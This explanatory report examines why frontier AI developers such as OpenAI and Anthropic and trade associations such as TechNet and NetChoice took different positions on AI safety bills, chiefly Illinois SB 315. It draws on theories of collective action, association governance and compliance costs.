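# Why AI firms and their trade associations take different positions on safety regulation

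## What are AI trade associations, and when does one diverge from a member?

In May 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic testified for an Illinois bill that would require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors to check that they follow them. TechNet, a trade association that had announced both companies as members in 2024, told an Illinois legislative committee that it remained concerned about the audits.

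A trade association is a body that firms fund to lobby and speak for them as a group. Most industries have several. In the United States they usually have 501(c)(6) tax status, which is meant for business leagues. The association pays no income tax on its dues and can lobby without limit, but it has to serve a line of business rather than a single company. Its paid staff, the secretariat, follow bills, write to legislators and testify at hearings. Members also lobby under their own names, so a legislator can get different advice on the same bill from a company and from an association it helps fund.

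The bills in question regulate safety in a narrow sense, with rules aimed at severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as help in building a biological weapon. They apply to frontier developers, the firms that train those systems, which legislators usually identify by revenue and by the computing power that goes into a model. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026), a report on the hearings for Illinois Senate Bill 315, gives that bill's revenue threshold as $500 million and names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies it would cover. Only a handful of firms are large enough to be covered, far fewer than belong to the associations that speak on these bills.

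### The associations

TechNet shows how broad a trade association's membership can be. *We are the Voice of American Innovation* describes TechNet's more than 100 members as ranging from startups to "the most iconic companies on the planet", in fields including advanced energy, gig work and finance. TechNet announced that Anthropic joined on the same day as the payments company Block, the venture fund SV Angel and Rover, an online marketplace for dog walking and pet sitting. TechNet's Executive Council includes Google's Kent Walker and Amazon's David Zapolsky, along with senior figures from Nasdaq, Etsy and Intuit.

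The members' money supports a fairly small organisation. Association Insight's directory entry *TechNet* lists revenue of about $15.75 million for 2024 and a staff of 54. If all of that revenue were dues split equally among 100 members, each would pay roughly $158,000 a year. Real dues are surely unequal, but an amount of this order is a very small expense for Google or OpenAI.

In return, TechNet lobbies for its members. It reports that its state team engaged on 808 bills in 2025 and that its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. That rate probably overstates the effect of its lobbying, because it is TechNet's own count and most state bills die whoever opposes them. Members also receive weekly reports on legislation, a monthly meeting on federal policy, trips to meet legislators, and fundraising events backed by TechNet's political action committees, which collect money for candidates.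 Axios (2024) reported that as companies grow and get involved in issues before Congress, they want groups like TechNet to support them and fight bills they oppose.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) dates from 1972 and is more international, with offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It also runs a litigation centre that challenges laws in court. An archived home page from January 2021 lists Amazon, Facebook, Google, BT and eBay among CCIA's members.

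NetChoice represents online businesses and campaigns for free enterprise and free expression on the internet. Its members include Meta, YouTube and Etsy, according to a court brief it filed with CCIA (CCIA, 2023). The members of Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, include Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

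The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) works mainly from Washington and describes its members as "the world's most innovative companies". *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic belonged to ITI until September 2026, when it left over a disagreement about chips.

Two other trade associations come from outside the consumer internet industry. BSA, also known as The Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. Microsoft helped found it in 1988. The US Chamber of Commerce has members in every sector of the economy, and AI developers are a small share of them. The Chamber does not publish a full membership list, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whose view it is giving on an AI bill.

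Some groups that appear at hearings have a narrower or looser base. Tech:NYC represents technology companies in New York, which has its own frontier AI law. Its board of 60 includes executives from Meta, IBM, Adobe and Airbnb.

The AI Alliance began in December 2023 as a coalition of IBM, Meta, Intel, Sony and Dell with universities, startups and foundations. Because its members include universities, it is only partly a trade association. It promotes open development of AI, in which others can inspect and build on a model. Fortune (2023) described it as an apparent attempt to challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that those three companies, along with Amazon and Anthropic, were absent at the launch.

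The American Innovators Network also spoke in Illinois. Schweikert describes it as a coalition of startups and small AI companies but doesn't name its funders. This omission is important because a coalition's funders may not be the firms whose interests it describes.

### Which AI firms belong to which body

The table covers associations that have at least one of the six firms as a recorded member. A dash means the records don't establish whether the firm was a member. Membership lists change, and associations seldom publish old ones, so each entry applies only to its date. Some entries come from third parties. Tech Oversight (2024), an advocacy group that campaigns against the large platforms, recorded Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as TechNet members when it checked in January 2022.

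| Association | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | joined Jan 2024 | joined June 2024 | June 2026 | Jan 2022 | – | June 2026 | TechNet, TechNet, Tech Oversight |
| CCIA | – | – | Jan 2021 | Jan 2021 (as Facebook) | – | Jan 2021 | CCIA |
| NetChoice | – | – | Oct 2023 (YouTube) | Oct 2023 | – | – | CCIA |
| Chamber of Progress | – | – | Aug 2025 | – | – | Aug 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
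| ITI | – | left Sept 2026 | – | – | – | – | Curi |
| AI Alliance | absent Dec 2023 | absent Dec 2023 | absent Dec 2023 | founder, Dec 2023 | absent Dec 2023 | absent Dec 2023 | Fortune, ITPro |
| Tech:NYC | – | – | – | on board, undated | – | – | Tech:NYC |

Google has been in at least four of these associations and Meta in at least five, counting the AI Alliance. When TechNet, CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress all object to a bill, a legislator hears from four groups, but some of the same companies fund more than one of them.

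OpenAI's and Anthropic's memberships in TechNet matter most for the Illinois case. TechNet announced OpenAI's membership on 24 January 2024 and Anthropic's on 6 June 2024. In the earlier announcement, TechNet said that adding OpenAI and the data company Scale AI strengthened its position as the leading US organisation working with lawmakers on AI regulation. Membership therefore gave the firms a lobbying operation and let TechNet speak about AI with AI developers among its members.

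The two companies were probably still TechNet members in May 2026, though neither date proves it. Neither company is known to have left, and Anthropic's break with ITI made the news. The claim that TechNet contradicted its own members in Illinois depends on this inference.

In April 2026 TechNet, CCIA, ITI and the Software & Information Industry Association supported Anthropic in court against the US Department of War, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) bases the associations' interest on their many members that sell to the government and use Anthropic's model, Claude, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic itself is a member. An association's support for a company on one issue is also a weak predictor of its position on the next. Four weeks after taking Anthropic's side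 in court, TechNet was objecting to the audit requirement in a bill that Anthropic supported.

Even a confirmed membership would not show that a firm agrees with every position its association takes. TechNet says that it advocates "member-endorsed positions", a phrase that leaves open how many members must endorse each one. The number of bills also makes full agreement unlikely. A company that agreed with TechNet on 95 percent of the 808 bills from 2025 would still have disagreed on about 40. It might reasonably keep paying its dues for the sake of the other 768, and it would barely have noticed most of the 40.

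### The Frontier Model Forum

All six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but it has a different purpose. It is an industry non-profit through which frontier developers share safety practices. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been members since July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

Any technology business that wants lobbying help can join TechNet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets entry conditions based on conduct. A member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It also needs a review process that can delay or stop a release. Members commit to take part in the Forum's workshops and to fund its safety work for at least three years.

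The membership page doesn't mention lobbying. That omission is weak evidence either way, but the membership conditions don't require members to agree on legislation. By joining, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all publicly accepted that frontier models carry serious risks, though they can still disagree about whether a state should require an audit.

### How a position gets on the record

A company's or association's registered position is the stance it enters in a legislature's record of who is for and against a bill. In California, committee staff commonly sort organisations into support, support if amended, oppose unless amended, and oppose. From the two middle categories, the bill's sponsor learns that a change to the text could win the organisation over or lose it. The Illinois system is less detailed. Anyone can file a "witness slip" before a committee hearing and mark themselves as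 a proponent, an opponent or neither, but the detail has to come from testimony and letters.

Firms and trade associations take positions on a particular version of a bill, and its text can change as it moves through the legislature. An Illinois bill starts in one chamber, where a committee hears witnesses and decides whether to send it to the full chamber, which may amend it before voting. The other chamber then repeats these steps, and the first chamber must agree to any changes. The governor then has 60 days to sign the bill, veto it, or return it with specific changes, called an amendatory veto.

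Senate Bill 315 moved through the Senate quickly. Its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, announced it on 13 May 2026. In committee that day, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Amendments the following week specified who may audit and what an audit must contain, and added protection for proprietary information. They also moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert reports that requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the non-profit Secure AI shaped these amendments. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5.

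The House took up the bill within days. NetChoice filed testimony against it on 26 May. In that testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) called the audit requirement "critically flawed" and its timeline unrealistic. Perlo (2026) reported in *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits* that the House passed the bill on 27 May.

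NetChoice kept lobbying. On 2 June, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill or, failing that, to use an amendatory veto to strike one subsection, Section 10(d). The second option would have left most of the law intact, and someone who saw only the word "opposition" on the House testimony would not have guessed that NetChoice might settle for it. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

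### Four situations that look alike

Strictly speaking, an association diverges from a member when the two state different positions on the same version of a rule. News reports of "the industry" splitting over a bill often mix this with other differences.

Illinois comes close to the pure case, in which a member openly contradicts its association. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). On 20 May, after that week's amendments had been proposed, TechNet's Ninia Linero was still objecting that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The companies and TechNet were responding to similar enough versions of the bill for their positions to be compared, and both companies were probably TechNet members.

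However, the companies backed a whole bill, while Linero attacked one provision, the audit clause. OpenAI said it supported the bill because it would help create a national standard for the most capable models. A company can support a bill despite disliking its audit clause, so the companies' private views of audits might be closer to TechNet's than the public record suggests. The record does show that the companies and TechNet disagreed over whether the audits were a good enough reason to hold the bill back.

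Much more often the association objects and the member says nothing. Google and Amazon both have executives on TechNet's Executive Council, yet Schweikert's account of the Illinois hearings gives no position for either. The same thing happens in Washington. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names 25 supporters of a package that includes the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies seek relief from federal rules. The list includes TechNet, ITI and NetChoice, as well as Meta and Microsoft under their own names, but not Google or Amazon. A silent member may agree with the association and see no reason to repeat its position, or it may have lost the argument inside the association and decided against a public fight. Outsiders can't tell which, so silence should not count as either divergence or agreement.

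An association can also disagree with a firm that does not belong to it. These disagreements are composition differences, and they are unsurprising because the two bodies speak for different companies. Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, told Illinois senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. OpenAI argued that a bill confined to the most capable models would leave smaller companies free to grow. The two disagreed about who would end up paying, but the network is a coalition of small companies and does not represent OpenAI.

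Whether a disagreement counts as a divergence or a composition difference can depend on its date. If ITI and Anthropic had taken opposite sides on a bill in August 2026, that would have been a divergence, but in October it would be a composition difference.

The last source of confusion is that a bill's text changes over time. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, first passed the legislature with an audit requirement similar to the Illinois one, but lost it during months of negotiation afterward, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An association that attacked the early text and a member that praised the final one need not have disagreed, because both may have disliked the audits. A firm and its association can also both register support for a bill but mean different drafts of it. Before treating two statements as a contradiction, a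 reader needs the date of each and the text that was in front of the committee on that date.

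## How does an association turn its members' interests into one position?

TechNet represents more than 100 companies, and in Illinois it had to take one position on audits for all of them. How an association settles on a position depends partly on why companies fund it, because its staff can't easily ignore the companies that keep it solvent.

### Why companies pay dues

When lobbyists defeat a costly bill, every company it would have covered benefits, including those that paid nothing towards the campaign. Olson (1965) concluded in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational members of a large group therefore won't voluntarily pay for a benefit they all share, even if they all want it. Each hopes to gain from lobbying that others pay for, which economists call free riding.

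Suppose that defeating a bill is worth $100,000 to each of 100 companies, and that a campaign against it costs $2 million. Together the companies stand to gain $10 million, so the campaign is worth its cost. But if one company's $20,000 share raises the chance of success by one percentage point, its expected benefit is only $1,000. It does better by keeping its money and hoping the other 99 pay. A company with $5 million at stake would have reason to pay, because the same percentage point is worth $50,000 to it.

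Olson therefore expected small groups, and groups with a few very interested members, to organise more easily. The big members pay more than their share, so the small ones can benefit while paying little. Larger groups need what he called selective incentives, which are benefits that only paying members receive. Trade associations of his day offered statistics, credit references on customers and technical advice. TechNet's weekly reports on legislation and trips to meet legislators serve the same purpose. On this view, lobbying is a by-product, because companies join for the services and some of their dues pay for lobbyists.

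A handful of very large companies supported and controlled the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), although it claimed to speak for manufacturers in general. According to figures Olson collected, about 5 percent of its members contributed about half its money, and less than 1 percent had held 63 percent of the directorships.

In an association like TechNet, a few members have a great deal at stake in a frontier AI bill, and most have little or nothing. Olson's argument implies that the few will lobby for themselves whatever TechNet does, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Illinois. The rest have little reason to spend time on TechNet's position, so it is left to whichever members care enough to take part, or to the staff.

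Olson also noticed that selective incentives make an association's positions depend less on its members' views. A company that joins for the services has a reason to stay even if it dislikes the lobbying, so the leadership can pursue aims that members don't share. He thought this might help explain why many lobbying organisations take positions that their members must find disagreeable.

### Keeping members and keeping access

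Olson's theory is mostly about members, but an association also has to deal with government, and what pleases one side can annoy the other. *The Organization of Business Interests* (Schmitter and Streeck, 1981) calls these two pressures the "logic of membership" and the "logic of influence". The first requires an association to offer companies enough to keep them paying. The second requires it to offer officials enough reliable information, political support or other benefits, such as a promise that members will comply, to get access and concessions.

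An audit bill can make it hard for an association to both influence legislation and satisfy all its members. The bill's sponsor would value an association that could promise its members' support in return for two changes to the text. By making that offer, the association's staff might win a place in the negotiations, but a member that opposes audits in any form might object and question why it pays dues. If the staff refuse to negotiate, that member is satisfied, but the sponsor stops consulting them.

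Schmitter and Streeck paired this conflict with another, between deliberation and efficiency. An association that hears every member before deciding has a stronger claim to represent them, but it is slow. The Illinois bill passed the House 14 days after it was announced, with amendments in between. An association of 100 companies could not have seriously debated each version in that time, so its staff would have had to rely on positions that members had already agreed or on their own judgement.

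Most business associations have both an elected president or chair, who usually also runs a member company, and a permanent manager, who runs the secretariat and its daily work. The manager formally answers to the elected leader, but Schmitter and Streeck observed that managers often play an active or even predominant part in policy. They saw this power as limited because executives from member companies are used to commanding people with much the same background as the association's staff, and tend to treat the staff as subordinates too.

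These ideas come from a plan for research, so they are hypotheses more than findings. Schmitter and Streeck couldn't say whether elected leaders or managers would lean more towards members or government. In *Re-Thinking the Logics of Collective Action by Interest Associations*, Schmitter later suggested that the same pressures may still operate but that their relative importance has changed.

### When companies lobby together and when alone

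Large companies can also bypass the association and send their own lobbyists. In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) found that close competitors lobby together more than other companies do, at least on trade policy, even though each has an incentive to free ride by letting a rival pay.

Their model has two domestic companies, each facing a foreign rival that sells an identical product. A tariff on the foreign product lets the domestic company raise its price. Each company can lobby for a tariff on its rival's product, or the two can form an association and lobby for a common tariff on both foreign products. The government cares about public welfare as well as the services lobbyists provide, so the companies have to compensate it for the harm tariffs do. Inside the association, each company contributes too little because part of the benefit goes to the other,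 and this free riding is a disadvantage of joint lobbying.

Competition for customers has the opposite effect. Suppose only one of two domestic companies gets tariff protection and raises its price. If their products are close substitutes, its customers switch to the other company and the tariff is worth little. A common tariff raises both prices, so customers have no cheaper alternative.

The result fits in two formulas. Let *s* measure how readily customers switch between the domestic products, from 0 (never) to 1 (the products are identical). Let *w* be the weight the government puts on public welfare relative to lobbying, and let *A* be the gap between the cost of production and the price at which nobody would buy. In equilibrium:

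- lobbying alone gets each company a tariff of A(1 − s) / (2 + w − s(1 + w));
- lobbying together gets a common tariff of A / (2(1 + w)).

Companies do better acting through the association once *s* exceeds w / (1 + w). With A = 12 and w = 1, that threshold is 0.5. If the products are unrelated (s = 0), a company gets a tariff of 4 alone and 3 through the association, so it acts alone. If they are close substitutes (s = 0.8), it gets about 1.7 alone and 3 through the association.

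Bombardini and Trebbi tested the prediction on US lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001, which show who paid and on what issue. For each industry, they calculated the share of spending on trade policy lobbying that came from individual companies instead of associations. The average was 67 percent, but many industries lobbied almost entirely one way or the other. The individual share was higher where products were harder to substitute. The difference was 4 to 6 percentage points in the observed shares and 18 to 28 points on the underlying scale that their statistical model estimates. The observed difference was smaller partly because so many industries were already at 100 percent. The individual share was also higher in industries dominated by a few large companies.

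Some of the mechanism for tariffs should also apply to safety rules. A company can pass on a cost more easily when its competitors bear it too, so close competitors share an interest in how a rule treats the whole industry. Most of TechNet's members aren't close competitors. Anthropic and the dog-walking marketplace Rover sell such different things that, under the model, each would lobby alone on rules specific to its own product.

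But the model can't explain why a company and its association would take opposite sides, because each company in it benefits when the other gets a tariff and so has no reason to object. When a safety bill would help some of an association's members and hurt others, the association needs some way of choosing between them.

### Four ways of adding up members' views

An association turns its members' views into one position through an aggregation rule, a procedure that may be formal or informal. *Group Talk* (Libgober and Li, 2024) models an association as nothing more than such a rule. Its opening example is the first meeting of the US Chamber of Commerce in 1913, where members voted 715 to 9 for a permanent commission on tariffs, a majority so large that almost any rule would have produced the same position.

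The rule matters when members are divided. Suppose an association has ten members, and a bill would help two of them and hurt the other eight. Member A would gain $20 million a year and B would gain $5 million. C would lose $10 million, and the other seven would lose $1 million each. Gains would total $25 million and losses $17 million, so the members as a group would be $8 million a year better off. A and C each pay 25 percent of the association's dues, B pays 15 percent, and the other seven pay 5 percent each.

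| Rule | Result | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up gains and losses | +8 | support |
| One vote per member | 2 for, 8 against | oppose |
| Votes weighted by dues | 40 for, 60 against | oppose |
| Unanimity, or a veto for each member | no agreement | silence |
| Staff discretion | depends on what the staff want | any of these |

The bill loses because a majority vote ignores how much each member stands to gain or lose. A's gain of 20 counts for no more than a small member's loss of 1. Weighting votes by dues doesn't solve this, because dues usually depend on a company's size, not its stake in a particular bill. A has twice as much at stake as C but pays the same dues. If A paid 36 percent of the dues and C paid 14, the weighted vote would change to 51 to 49 in favour, even though the bill's effects would be the same.

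Under a veto, C can stop the association from supporting the bill and A can stop it from opposing it. The outcome is hardest to predict when staff have discretion. A secretariat that wanted to maximise its members' total profits would support the bill, while one that worried most about losing C's dues would oppose it. The staff might also keep quiet to avoid offending either of the two members that pay the most dues.

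In principle, A could buy the others' support. Compensating everyone who loses would cost it 17 and still leave it 3 ahead. It could win a simple majority by paying only four of the small members a little over 1 each. Companies can't realistically pay one another for votes, but they can trade support on one bill for support on another.

The bill's sponsor could more easily exempt the seven small members. Their losses would fall to zero, and the members who still had a stake would favour the bill by 2 to 1, or by 40 to 25 when weighted by dues. The $500 million revenue threshold in the Illinois bill was an exemption of this kind. If small members believed the threshold would protect them, their direct costs can't explain an association's opposition. Either they expected the costs to reach them anyway, or the objection came from elsewhere in the association.

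### What associations' own rules look like

The best evidence on associations' actual governing rules is *Who Governs the Business Association?* (2026), for which Egerod, Libgober and Thieme asked the US tax authorities for the governing documents of 328 randomly chosen business associations and received them for 112. Of these, 46 percent gave each member one vote. Another 22 percent had some non-voting members but treated the rest equally, and 9 percent put every member on the board. Only 10 percent tied votes to size or contributions. In 6 percent, the board chose its own successors and ordinary members had no vote. These percentages are rough because the documents weren't missing at random.

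The US Chamber of Commerce's model bylaws for new local chambers offer two versions of the voting clause. One gives each member a single vote, and the other gives extra votes, up to ten, to members that invest more. Libgober and Li cite reports that the national Chamber itself has moved away from setting positions by members' votes and towards tying them to what individual members contribute.

Most of these rules govern elections to the board. The board, or the staff it appoints, then decides on bills, so members with equal votes for directors can still have very unequal influence over policy. Egerod and colleagues found plenty of inequality at that stage. Among associations with data on dues, 87 percent charged some members more than others. Companies with a seat on an association's board had more than eight times the assets of other companies in their industry and were 25 percentage points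 more likely to lobby on their own.

Associations became more likely to lobby after a company that lobbies joined their board, which suggests that board seats influence what an association does. The effect was concentrated among large companies and among associations whose boards changed slowly. But whether an association lobbies at all is a crude measure, and it doesn't show whether the association's position moved towards the new member's view.

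A board can also change an association's position by changing who can be a member. In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, a US finance association, decided that only Visa, Mastercard and banks holding $25 billion or more in assets could remain members. That forced out 37 companies, including State Farm, whose chief executive was about to become the association's chairman.

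There is much less evidence about tech associations. TechNet's Executive Council includes Google and Amazon, but also the software company Box, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and small companies such as Proof and CrowdSmart. TechNet lists the council's members but doesn't give a voting rule. If each seat has one vote, the small and medium-sized companies could outvote the largest ones.

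TechNet engaged on 808 bills in 2025, more than three per working day, so its members can't have voted on each one. Most likely, members approve general principles, staff apply them to particular bills, and a large member can intervene when it cares enough. That would leave most state bills to the staff's discretion, with something like an informal veto for important members. TechNet's bylaws probably wouldn't settle the question, since bylaws mostly deal with electing the board.

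### Why opposition is easier to agree on than support

An association's members have to accept the same text to support a bill together, but they can oppose it for contradictory reasons as long as they all prefer current law.

Suppose three companies, D, E and F, all want a safety law. D wants developers to publish safety plans, with no audits. E wants audits, along with protection from lawsuits for companies that pass them. F wants a single federal law that overrides state laws. A state legislator then proposes audits without protection from lawsuits. D objects to the audits, E objects to the missing protection, and F objects because it is a state bill. If each would rather have no law than this one, their association can oppose the bill unanimously, even though all three companies can truthfully say in public that they favour regulation.

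The legislator might then propose each company's preferred version in turn. If D, E and F each dislike the other two versions more than they dislike having no law, every version loses by two votes to one. The association ends up defending having no law, even though each member would prefer its own version.

This argument depends on how much members dislike each other's versions of a bill. A company that finds audits wasteful may still support a bill that requires them because it prefers that bill to no law. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been in this position in Illinois, since they endorsed the bill as a whole. The argument is strongest when members disagree about something basic, such as whether states should legislate at all. Explaining why AI companies disagree about such things requires looking at their businesses.

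Opposition is also safer while a bill is still changing, because an association that endorses a draft may end up committed to a bill that no longer contains what its members liked. If it registers "oppose unless amended" instead, it can request each member's preferred amendment under a single position and wait to see how the bill changes.

### What the staff gain from a visible threat

Members' dues pay the secretariat's salaries, so its staff have to show members what they are getting for the money. When a bill that would have made a company pay for audits is defeated, the benefit is obvious. It is harder to show the value of a clause that the staff quietly improved, because the member still ends up with a new obligation and has to take the staff's word that it would have been worse.

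Counting wins also gives an association a reason to oppose bills. If 80 percent of state bills fail anyway, an association that opposes every bill will "prevail" 80 percent of the time without influencing a single vote, compared with 20 percent for one that supports every bill. Associations do advertise such numbers. TechNet reports a rate of 87 percent, though it supports some bills as well.

A threat also helps associations recruit members. When the AI companies Cohere and ElevenLabs joined TechNet in October 2024, Axios pointed out that new AI regulation might apply to Cohere and that debates over AI transparency could draw in ElevenLabs. This fits Schmitter and Streeck's earlier argument that companies in growing markets have little need of associations until regulation or labour militancy forces them to respond together. They also expected such companies to unite easily because growth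 softens competition, but this does not describe AI developers well.

Schmitter and Streeck list organisational self-interest among the things that shape an association. One could infer from their theory and Olson's that staff exaggerate threats, but none of the studies above tested this. Long tenure would make exaggeration easier, because an executive who has outlasted several boards knows more about past bills than the people supervising them. In about half of the associations that Egerod and colleagues tracked, the same chief executive stayed for at least seven years at some point between 2010 and 2020, while most boards turned over faster. Egerod and colleagues nonetheless doubt that staff often take full control, because dissatisfied companies can leave.

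The logic of influence also restrains an association, because legislators learn to discount one that predicts disaster from every bill, and it then has less access to offer its members. Staff have good reason to oppose bills visibly, but also some reason not to oppose every one. NetChoice seems to have compromised between the two when it asked Governor Pritzker to strike one subsection if he wouldn't veto the whole bill.

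### Does the lowest common denominator explain opposition?

A rule that protects every member from positions it dislikes leads an association to take a weak position on regulation, not a negative one. People often explain an association's opposition to regulation by saying that it takes the "lowest common denominator" position, meaning one weak or negative enough that no important member objects. This explanation treats weak and negative positions as if they were the same.

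A rough calculation shows how strongly a unanimity rule favors silence. Suppose a bill has five contested clauses, and each of ten members has a 10 percent chance of finding any given clause unacceptable. Each member then has a 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, chance of accepting the whole bill. If members decide independently, all ten accept it about 0.5 percent of the time and all ten reject it about 0.01 percent of the time. Under unanimity, the association would therefore be silent more than 99 percent of the time. Under majority voting, at least six of the ten would support the bill about 61 percent of the time. Real members' objections overlap, which makes agreement more common than this, but the calculation gives no reason to expect opposition.

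Association leaders' accounts of their own practice also better fit the view that associations stay silent when members disagree. In The Loop's *The representative capacity of European umbrella groups*, one leader describes getting the disagreeing members on the phone or in a room. If they still can't agree, the group either deletes the point from its response or reports its members' differing views.

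Two business associations responded differently to the US trade bill of 1962. President Kennedy wanted wide powers to negotiate lower tariffs, which would help exporters and hurt companies that competed with imports. As Egerod and colleagues recount, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) took no position. The US Chamber of Commerce lobbied hard for the bill, though it didn't support the aid for companies and workers that imports displaced. A majority of the Chamber's board favoured the bill, and the board passed an emergency resolution that bound the organisation until members could vote at the annual meeting. The Chamber was already friendlier to free trade than NAM, so the emergency procedure wasn't the only difference between them. The case shows that a divided association can stay silent or support a bill, as well as oppose it.

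To explain opposition from the lowest common denominator, the most plausible further assumption is that all members accepted a standing principle earlier, which the staff can apply without asking them again. Schmitter and Streeck expected companies with very different products to share only a few, very general interests. For technology companies, these would be things like low compliance costs and one national standard instead of fifty state ones. Such principles count against almost any state safety bill. Once they are in place, the veto favors opposition, because a member that likes the bill has to persuade the association to make an exception, and any other member can refuse.

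An association would also side with the members a bill would hurt if it feared them more than the members who would gain. A company that expects the bill to hurt it may threaten to stop paying dues. One that expects to gain can endorse the bill under its own name, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and may see no need to fight for it inside the association. In the ten-member example, the staff would then side with C and leave A to state its own position.

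The two assumptions can be told apart, at least in principle. If an association acts on a standing principle against new rules, it should oppose bills that add obligations and support bills that remove them, even when its members are divided. The record of TechNet, ITI and NetChoice fits this pattern so far, since all three backed Senator Cruz's package, which would let AI companies seek relief from federal rules. If an association mainly fears losing members, its opposition should depend on who would be hurt, and it should go quiet or change sides when an amendment satisfies the loudest objector. TechNet's complaint in Illinois, that auditors would have no national standards to work from, is compatible with both assumptions. It appeals to a general principle that any member could accept, and it would also suit a large member that disliked audits and preferred not to say so.

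## Why do AI firms want different safety rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic both train frontier models, sell access to them and offer a chatbot to the public. Both backed the Illinois audit law. In the same year, they took opposite sides on two other state bills, one limiting developers' liability for catastrophes and one requiring developers to let outsiders assess how dangerous their models are. Companies with less similar businesses disagree about more basic questions, such as whether powerful models should be available for anyone to download. Differences in what a rule would cost each company explain many of these disagreements, but they explain the ones between OpenAI and Anthropic less well.

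### Compliance costs and the moat accusation

Much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed. A developer required to publish a safety framework, report incidents and hire an auditor must do so whether it has a million customers or a hundred million. Suppose this costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, 1 percent for one that takes in $500 million, and 100 percent for a startup that takes in $5 million. Large companies are therefore likely to object less to such rules, and small ones are likely to ask for exemptions.

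A large company may gain from a safety rule that burdens its competitors more. Economists call backing a rule for this reason "raising rivals' costs." If a rule costs company A $2 million and its rival B $20 million, B may have to raise its prices or release its next model later. If A then wins customers worth $5 million in profit, it ends up $3 million ahead, even if the rule doesn't improve safety.

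Critics make a version of this argument when they accuse AI companies of supporting regulation to build a "moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. The argument has some basis in the industry's economics. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and each additional use costs very little. They warned regulators to watch for incumbents that use lobbying to deter new companies.

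The usual reply is that size thresholds exempt small firms. A startup below the Illinois revenue threshold doesn't have to pay for an audit, so the requirement can't keep it out of the market. Vipra and Korinek's analysis partly supports this reply, because if training costs already keep most companies from building frontier models, a few million dollars for compliance adds little to the barrier. A company that wanted to keep startups out would also lobby for a low threshold, but OpenAI argued in Illinois for limiting the bill to the most capable models.

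However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete mainly with each other, and a rule that covers only companies above a threshold can still cost one of them much more than another. A growing company also takes on the full fixed cost of compliance soon after it crosses the threshold. The accusation that large developers support regulation to hold back competitors is therefore weak when the competitors are startups, but more plausible when they are other large developers.

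### Practices a firm already follows

A company that already does what a safety law requires has to spend little more to comply, so the law mostly binds companies that have done less. Anthropic backed a bill before the Illinois General Assembly whose findings state that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public.

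A careful developer has a legitimate reason to support a law requiring precautions it already takes, because without one it pays for precautions that its rivals can skip. It might also want to burden those rivals or make their models safer. Any of these motives could lead it to support the same bill, so it is hard to tell from that support alone which one is at work. But if a company's position depends on its existing practice, it should support rules up to roughly the level of that practice and be less enthusiastic about stricter ones.

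Anthropic says it is giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A law that made all large developers admit outside evaluators would probably require less change at Anthropic than at a company with no such arrangement.

### Liability and the Illinois shield

A company's position should also depend on how much it expects to lose in court. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person can recover damages by showing that a product's maker failed to take reasonable care. A safety bill can increase those losses by creating new grounds for lawsuits, or reduce them by protecting companies that meet certain conditions.

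Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have reduced it. Under the bill, as summarised in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it met two conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website.

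The shield applied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. It extended to cases in which AI helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

A developer could also meet the publishing requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security rules, or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. A developer that had already accepted the European rules would have gained the shield with very little extra work.

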